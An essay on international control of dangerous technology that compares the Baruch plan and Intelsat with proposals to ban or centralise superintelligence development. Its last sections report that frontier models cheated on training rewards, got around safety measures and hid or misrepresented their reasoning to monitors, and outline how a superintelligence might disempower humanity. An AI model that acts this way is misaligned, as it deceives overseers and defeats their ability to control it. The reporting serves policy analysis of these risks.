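In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three business executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

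The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Many of the steps in preparing uranium are the same for a power station as for a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended. One large enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students. Good engineers would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research themselves might not recognise a new way of making bomb material. Governments would also suspect their rivals of cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat too.

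Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that produced material suitable for bombs. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would learn of new dangers first. It would have been the only body in the world authorised to possess the dangerous technology. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors and, under licence, build some kinds of power station.

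Sole ownership would have made inspection much easier. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal, whatever the owner said it was for. Inspectors would not have to prove bad intent, and other governments would get an early warning.

The plan relied on two technical assumptions. The first was that producing atomic energy on a large scale required uranium, which limited what the Authority had to control. The second was that "denaturing" reactor fuel, by mixing in a different isotope, would make it very hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge this second assumption misguided in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the episode can teach about governing AI and other new technologies. Scientists criticised the idea soon after the plan became public, and the plan's own consultants had already admitted that a determined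 state could undo the process.

They also planned for the Authority's collapse. It could not defend its plants against the country where they stood, so it would spread plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs, and no country would have a large head start. The drawback was that countries without a nuclear industry would acquire one. When the American government presented the plan, it estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized an Authority plant.

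### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. He presented his version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment.

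The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Before that, the Authority would take over its functions in stages. One of its earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, and its staff would need access to Soviet territory for the survey.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban and destroy the weapons first.

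| Subject | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up after controls are working | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
| Dangerous plants and materials | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Checks on compliance | Begin early, with a survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council |
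| Punishment | Penalties set by treaty, with no veto | Penalties set by national law; the veto remains |

N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that at the end of July Gromyko said critics had misunderstood the last point, and that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace.

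Baruch argued mostly about the veto. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, replied that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had no strategic importance. This is convincing for a war between great powers. But most members of the Council sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union would have had no legal way to stop lesser penalties against itself. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch left himself little room to compromise by telling Americans so often how much the veto mattered.

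The Commission approved the essential principles of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to an American government chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. A press report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that the Commission recommended one comprehensive treaty, with the ban on national atomic weapons as only one part. The abstentions amounted to a veto, because a system meant to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union was of little use without Soviet participation.

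### Who goes first?

The hardest disagreement was about the order of the steps. For example, Country A has atomic bombs. Country B has none, but it has secret mines and laboratories and could eventually build some. They agree that B will reveal its sites in stage one and that A will give up its bombs in stage two.

Compared with having no agreement, B gains 4 (in invented units) if both stages take place. If A stops after stage one, B loses 6, because A still has its bombs and now knows where to aim them. Let p be the chance, in B's view, that A will follow through. B should go first only if

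4p ≥ 6(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 0.6.

If A goes first instead, A bears the risk. Suppose A also gains 4 if both stages take place, but loses 12 if it gives up its bombs and B then keeps its sites closed and builds its own. A should go first only if it thinks the chance that B will follow through is at least 0.75. If each country thinks the other has a one-half chance of following through, neither will start, even though both would gain 4 from completing the agreement.

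Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the American plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have stopped partway through and lost little.

The consultants had made a similar point to reassure Americans. If the plan broke down during the transition, they wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" (quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). They thought the schedule was negotiable and would affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work. But for the Soviet government, the schedule determined how much danger it would be in for several years.

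That danger was real. In the late 1940s several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. This was impractical partly because military planners did not know where the targets were. They could have found out from a survey of Soviet mines followed by inspections.

The Soviet plan put the United States in A's position. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, while Soviet ground forces in Europe remained much larger than its own. A Soviet bomb programme could have continued in secret, and the Americans would have had little besides the proposed committee to detect it.

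Smaller steps can reduce the risk. If B could reveal a tenth of its sites in return for a tenth of A's bombs, it would lose far less than 6 if A broke its promise in the first round. American officials had looked for some flexibility of this kind in a State Department plan of December 1945, which allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete.

But the concessions were hard to divide or reverse. Once foreigners had found a Soviet laboratory, the Soviet Union could not have hidden it again. The United States would still have known how to build bombs after giving them up, and if it had given up only nine-tenths of them, it would still have been the only country with any. It had only about seven in early 1946 and did not want Moscow to find out. The NPT later settled the order by having the states without nuclear weapons go first.

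### Could any version have succeeded?

Better stages might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Joseph Stalin might have rejected every version of it. After Hiroshima he was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

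American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb to make up for their country's smaller army in Europe, and they expected the monopoly to last many years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Baruch and his advisers would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government was doing much the same and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

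Others might blame incompetence. Truman gave Baruch the power to make policy and soon regretted it. The friends Baruch chose as advisers knew little about atomic energy. Because of secrecy, nobody in the government, including Truman, had a clear idea of how many bombs the country owned.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider these mistakes secondary and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They emphasize a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. In their view, success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or two superpowers with roughly equal forces.

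This seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the case about sequencing. If Stalin would have refused every offer, his refusal of this one does not show that a fairer sequence would have failed with another leader. The United States also never made an offer that would have tested him. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

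The American offer is still surprising, because the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and formally proposed to hand it over within a year of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the offer to fear of the bomb, the recent experience of war, new international institutions and intense lobbying by scientists. They also find that support was shallow, since some of it came from people who did not expect to have to give anything up. A government's public backing for international ownership is therefore weak evidence that it would carry out the final stage.

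### Intelsat and the American majority

The satellite organisation Intelsat did come into being, but its members had a much less ambitious purpose, which was to create a single worldwide system for carrying telephone calls and television. Its founding rules are in the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), which opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day.

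The treaty listed 19 prospective founders: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and 15 European states. Each received a quota, which set its share of the costs and the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75% and the Vatican 0.05%. The initial cost estimate was $200 million, so the United States would owe $122 million and the Vatican $100,000. A member needed at least 1.5% for a seat on the committee, but smaller members could combine their quotas and share a seat.

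The United States had a quota of 61 points, so it could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, including those on satellite design, budgets, prices, launches and large contracts, needed its votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members, for a total of 73.5. Britain and France together could supply enough. Nothing could pass without the United States, because the other members had only 39 points combined. Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Australia could block a major decision if all five opposed it, because the remaining members had only 11.9 points.

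If the committee remained deadlocked for sixty days, the support that America needed from other members to pass some decisions about the first satellites fell to 8.5 points. Britain, its largest partner, held 8.4, so the two countries still could not have passed these decisions alone.

The United States had a further advantage because the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, an American company that held the American quota, also managed the system. Comsat recommended which satellites to buy and selected most of the contractors, although the committee had to approve every contract above $500,000.

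New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17%. New members could therefore cut the American share from 61% to about 50.6% at most, so the United States would keep its majority however many countries joined.

They had also agreed to renegotiate. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and these had to give every member a chance to help determine general policy. A conference met in Washington that February, and its agenda included membership, structure and voting, according to INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969). The permanent agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and entered into force on 12 February 1973, according to United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications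 Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), about three years later than planned. It created an assembly in which each state had one vote and tied investment shares to members' use of the satellites. It also limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the governing board, ending an American majority that had lasted less than nine years.

### Why other countries accepted Intelsat's terms

Joining Intelsat brought practical benefits. Members owned part of the system and earned a return on their investment. When bids were similar in quality, price and delivery time, the managers had to try to spread contracts among members roughly in line with their quotas. Within the system, members could use inventions made under new Intelsat contracts without paying royalties. No member had to contribute more than its share of the original $200 million, and any member could leave on three months' notice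 after settling its debts.

The treaty also separated the right to use the satellites from the right to run them. Its preamble promised access to all states, and any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, could apply to join. Many countries signed besides the original 19, including India, Algeria, Indonesia and Egypt. For most of them, a minor share in a working system was better than the alternative of having no satellites, since the United States was the only country in the group that could launch one into the required orbit.

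America's allies and many poorer countries accepted Intelsat's unequal voting rules. The Soviet Union, America's only rival with comparable technology, could have built its own system and stayed out. In 1971 it and its allies founded a separate organisation, Intersputnik.

Intelsat is good evidence that states will accept a junior position in a joint project if they get a useful service, pay in proportion to their influence and can expect to renegotiate. The scheduled renegotiation probably mattered a great deal. Intelsat's members needed a new agreement that two-thirds of them would join, and the United States could not reach that share alone. NPT members got a similar opportunity in 1995, but a simple majority could make the old terms permanent.

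The satellite example is much weaker evidence about a ban. The 1964 treaty did not forbid members to build their own satellites, so complying with it required them to give up almost nothing. A country that lost a vote might pay higher charges or miss out on a contract, but it did not have to fear that the majority would use the satellites to threaten it. Members of an authority that alone could make atomic explosives, or superintelligence, would have to consider that possibility before agreeing to accept majority decisions.

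Even in Intelsat, the United States kept its most sensitive technology, the rockets that launch satellites, out of the arrangement. These rockets have much in common with long-range missiles. The treaty excluded the cost of developing launch rockets from the shared budget and exempted them from its rules on sharing inventions.

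## Who would be exempt under the AI proposals now on the table?

The plans published since 2023 can be unequal in how they share out permission to develop advanced AI, votes on how the rules work, and access to the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. A treaty that exempts nobody could still put two governments in charge of everyone else. A treaty could also forbid every country to build superintelligence alone but give each an equal say in the one laboratory allowed to try.

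The NPT is unequal mainly in what it permits states to do, but the five nuclear-weapon states can also each veto amendments. Unequal access to AI chips is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export restrictions, which also affect lawful uses. A country that cannot buy AI chips will struggle both to train a dangerous model and to run a harmless one for its hospitals.

Several of the plans cover not only superintelligence but also artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly everything people can. They include AGI because it might lead quickly to superintelligence.

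### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid anyone else from carrying out training runs above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Companies that rent out computing power would have to block larger runs, and governments would check one another's enforcement. The threshold would fall as training methods improved.

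MAGIC would first try to redesign models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, so that researchers could prove them safe. If that worked, it would slowly make them more capable, and if not, it would stop and wait for new ideas. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and would have no internet connection.

The United States and China might lead the founding coalition, but the coalition would have to promise early on that all other countries could take part. *Taking control* (2023), another paper that proposes MAGIC, calls for democratic oversight and would let development proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. That wording could describe either a body with one vote per country or one run from Washington and Beijing.

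Members would share in what the laboratory produced, at first scientific results such as new medical treatments and later the profits from more general systems. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries take part in the moratorium but only a few in the most advanced research. Even scientists from member states would see MAGIC's findings only after a security review. Countries that stayed out, or joined and broke the rules, would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and the machines that make the chips.

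The proposal explicitly leaves aside whether governments would agree to it. In September 2026 Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote it, urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). This is consistent with the earlier MAGIC plan, which depended on a ban for everyone else.

A year after MAGIC, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge outlined a project with a much smaller group of owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies jointly carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot, invest more if it went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last, so others would already have written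 the institution's rules before China became involved.

Belfield expected the cost of training to help concentrate development. If the trends of 2024 continued, the largest training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Very few companies or states could afford that alone. Belfield acknowledged that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms made such large runs unnecessary, or if training could be spread over many sites.

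### An American majority of 52%

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published the most detailed design for an exempt project, including a draft treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation whose voting rules it adapts. MacAskill describes it as a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

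The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make essential parts or equipment for the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is left out because including it as a founder would make it harder to bring China in. MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy a stake later. He concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

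The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than these companies would otherwise attempt. A member could train its own model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold.

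Votes would be allocated by share ownership, except that companies would get none. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept to the threshold and did not attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries and to companies.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, because these need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these include which company develops AGI, what limits apply to the values and loyalties built into it, when to release it, and whether a country is in good standing. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, barely more than two-thirds, so if one founder with an average stake objected, the United States would need votes from non-founding shareholders.

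That check could fail, because the draft is unclear about how to count the companies' shares. If those shares are left out of the total and companies buy 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, which is exactly two-thirds, and could take major decisions alone.

In MacAskill's main text, a second safeguard requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Four founders could then block the United States regardless of how the shares were counted. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. For Britain or Japan, that omission could matter more than whether they owned 2% or 4% of the project.

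MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards, in case the United States tried to take over the project. Half the computing power would be on American territory, but the leaders of every founding state could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would take six founders.

The 10% reserved for countries in good standing would bring them money but hardly any power. Half of it would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country took part, India would receive about 0.9%, slightly less than the 1% of investment that MacAskill requires for a seat on the governing board. A country of ten million people would receive about 0.03%. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, that country would receive about $320 million, or $32 per person.

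Countries in good standing would also get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that lost good standing would be cut off from all AI-related trade. The arrangement would be provisional, like Intelsat's original terms, with a permanent agreement due five years after AGI arrived or in 2045, whichever came first. The United States might therefore keep its majority while the most important decisions were being made.

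### Who could buy chips

Belfield calls his proposed Secure Chips Agreement a non-proliferation treaty for AI, but unlike the NPT, it does not name permanent authorised possessors. A state could import the most advanced chips if a new International AI Agency had certified that the state regulated its AI developers properly. The agency would also promote research and the sharing of benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

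Any country could in principle qualify, which makes this agreement more like the conditions that nuclear suppliers adopted in 2011 for selling enrichment technology. The countries that make the chips would still strongly influence what counted as proper regulation. And a certified country could buy chips without any say in the American-led project that trained the most powerful models.

Withholding chips might work better than withholding nuclear equipment has. According to Belfield, each type of dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas for many of the steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work. That advantage would shrink if China or another country built its own full supply chain.

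MacAskill's draft is stricter towards countries that obey the ban but do not join. Its list of membership benefits includes the right to buy chips at least as good as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022. Compliant non-members could pay to use the project's models over the internet, but could not equip their own data centres with such chips, even to run systems that the treaty allowed.

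The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a ban that exempts no project and also rations chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would normally let members buy chips and require sellers to refuse non-members. Even members could buy chipmaking machines only if the United States and China both agreed.

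Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join the agreement, build a chip industry with imported equipment and then leave, much as an NPT member could after building enrichment plants. Their solution resembles President Bush's 2004 proposal on enrichment technology, except that two governments would judge each buyer instead of applying a fixed rule.

### Bans with no exempt developer

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would remain until there was broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement exempts nobody. It is too short to be a treaty, and it does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

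MIRI's draft turns a similar demand into detailed rules. It bars all parties from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

Many models already in use in 2025 exceeded these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, twenty times the maximum. Under MacAskill's treaty, anyone could train a model with fifty times as much computation as GPT-4 without asking permission. Scher and colleagues want to stop nearly all progress towards more powerful general systems, while MacAskill wants to reserve the next stages for one project.

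The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running efficiently, those chips would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily, but not the upper one.

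Better training methods would gradually undermine this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts what members' scientists can research, publish and teach about more efficient training and better AI chips.

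The agreement's technical body could permit larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for ending the ban, possibly after decades, which include the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project". A lawful developer might then appear once the ban had served its purpose, whereas MAGIC would operate while a ban was in force.

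On 23 September 2026, American legislators also introduced a bill for a permanent national ban and a new federal department to enforce it (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar. Whether this would bind the government's own military laboratories depends on how the law defines "entity". Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke the law.

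The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the bill would forbid much of what others call AGI. It would also pause advanced AI development until the new department had rules in place. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Until those efforts succeeded, American developers would have to stop while foreign ones could continue, whereas the NPT exempts its most powerful members from the ban it places on others.

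More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

### Two governments with a veto

MIRI's draft would bar the United States and China from building superintelligence but give them most of the power over the agreement. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and the budget, choose the head of the technical body and approve surprise inspections. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the council later if the existing members accepted them. Until then, they might attend selected discussions without a vote.

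This power would extend to individual training runs. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve it in writing. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. An American company would need a Chinese signature for the same kind of run, and a Chinese company would need an American one. The two rivals would therefore restrain each other, but Brazil would have no such power over either.

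The draft also mentions chips with built-in controls that would let the council switch them off if inspectors could not verify how their owners were using them. If all large data centres had such chips, the United States and China could jointly shut down computing in a third country. The NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states no power this direct over other members.

Scher and colleagues justify the small council partly on the grounds that no AI ban could work without the two leading countries. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, so the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it. This is much faster than amending the NPT, but either government could let a stricter limit expire.

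Inspection might be unequal in practice too. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive checks than commercial ones, with fewer foreign inspectors inside. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement could be harder to sustain if members thought this unfair. The countries with the most sensitive data centres, including the two on the council, would probably benefit most.

Even so, the United States and China would have to stop the forbidden activity themselves and accept monitoring at home, which the five nuclear-weapon states have never had to do. The regime is therefore not discriminatory in the sense used for the NPT. Its inequality is in who makes and enforces the rules. A country could object to that as strongly as to an exempt project, but the remedy would be different, such as a larger council or an end to the individual vetoes.

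### Slowing down with several developers

Other plans would slow AI development without handing it to one body. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced Plan A, a long scenario that they describe as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, after which dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

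*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which training stops temporarily while governments negotiate, then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. Companies at the frontier would have to publish their algorithms and let others examine their models, but they would not publish the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Governments could negotiate a ban on any line of research they saw as dangerous.

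Under the deal, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. China could threaten the American chips in the same way. Either side would therefore lose much of its computing power if it provoked a breakdown.

This plan would permit development much more widely than MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, but it is hard to tell how countries would vote. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes. It cites an episode in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators do, and the two presidents argue until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban covering both countries.

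In Plan A's scenario, governments generally ban a practice when most of them think it unsafe, with each country "weighted by bargaining clout". One of the plan's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and preferred to keep it loose, but would welcome a better design. As it stands, Plan A might give the United States and China as much influence as MIRI's draft does, but without a written rule that others could try to change.

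The leading proposal from a company would let existing developers continue their work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI, but no halt to training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would first work inside each company, a step Anthropic committed to. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not follow strictly in that order.

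Amodei wants this slower pace to preserve the United States' lead. Nobody would lose permission to develop AI, so the plan is not a ban with an exemption, but it might still keep countries in their present ranking. In November a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for AI legislation.

### What governments had offered by December 2026

Governments' public initiatives in autumn 2026 were much vaguer than these plans. During the UN General Assembly's opening week in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to that week, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI developers and stop the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. Countries would bar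 companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. A large market such as the EU could pressure foreign developers this way without a treaty or an exempt project.

Trump then signed an agreement with technology companies on voluntary safety rules, including measures on cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. The talks involved the same two governments that MIRI would put on its council, but neither had announced a ban or a joint laboratory.

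The table compares the main plans that would forbid or closely control the development of superintelligence.

| Proposal | Who may develop | Who decides | What the others receive | How outsiders are stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | One international laboratory | Member states, under a treaty | Scientific results and a share of the profits, for members | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
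| Secure Chips Agreement and allied project (2024) | An American-led project, which gradually absorbs others | The United States and its allies; an international agency certifies national rules | Advanced chips, for certified states | No advanced chips |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | One project, through hired companies; others above 10²⁷ operations only with its approval | Shareholding states, with 52% for the United States and a two-thirds rule for major decisions | Some profits, use of models and promises about sovereignty; chips for members only | No AI-related trade |
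| Prohibition statement (October 2025) | Nobody, until scientists and the public agree | Left open | No separate benefits | Left open |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | Nobody above 10²⁴ operations, except for approved safe uses | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | Monitored use of chips and existing models | No chips, then sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the project |
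| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Nobody under American jurisdiction | American law and a new federal department | No separate benefits | Export controls and international agreements |
| Plan A (2026) | Dozens of companies, at an agreed pace | Governments, by bargaining | Published research | Inspections and the threat of destroying chips |

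## Would an exempt project defeat the purpose of the ban?

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would each allow one project to build AI that everyone else would be forbidden to build. If the ban is meant to keep people from losing control of superintelligence, it is not obvious why any project should be exempt, because an international laboratory could lose control of it too. Supporters of an exemption reply that a project without competitors could be much more careful than today's companies.

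### The case against any exemption

The safety objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The main danger of superintelligence is that people will lose control of it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to prevent that.
3. The danger does not depend on who builds the system.
4. So the ban should exempt no builder.

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI might disempower humanity on purpose, for instance to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Developers cannot rule this out because they do not write an AI's goals directly. An automated training process sets the system's weights, and nobody can confidently predict how the system will act in situations unlike its training. Regulators and international bodies have no better solution to this problem than the companies do.

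The objection also makes it hard to justify a compute threshold that applies to everyone except one laboratory. If training above the threshold is safe, other states will ask why they are forbidden to do it, and if it is unsafe, the laboratory should not do it either. An exemption makes sense only if there are cases in between, where the danger depends on how the builder behaves.

### What developers report about their own models

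Some of the newest evidence that control is an unsolved problem comes from the leading AI companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies said that the strongest unreleased models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. These models were not yet superintelligent, since they did not surpass people in virtually every field.

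The sources linked the problem partly to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Monitoring has also become harder. Researchers used to read the reasoning a model wrote out before acting, but some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

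The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is hard to tell how often control failed or how badly. But neither company denied the problem in the replies that Mills printed. Some of the sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An exempt project would also keep its strongest models internal, at least at first. Good security makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model, but the model could still deceive the staff who work with it.

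### Would a monopolist be safer?

In his November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejects the idea that the danger is the same for every builder. He disputes the comparison of building AI to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes safe development is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

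Competition limits how long a developer can hold back. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

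The delay may have achieved little, because other research continued. The forecaster Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

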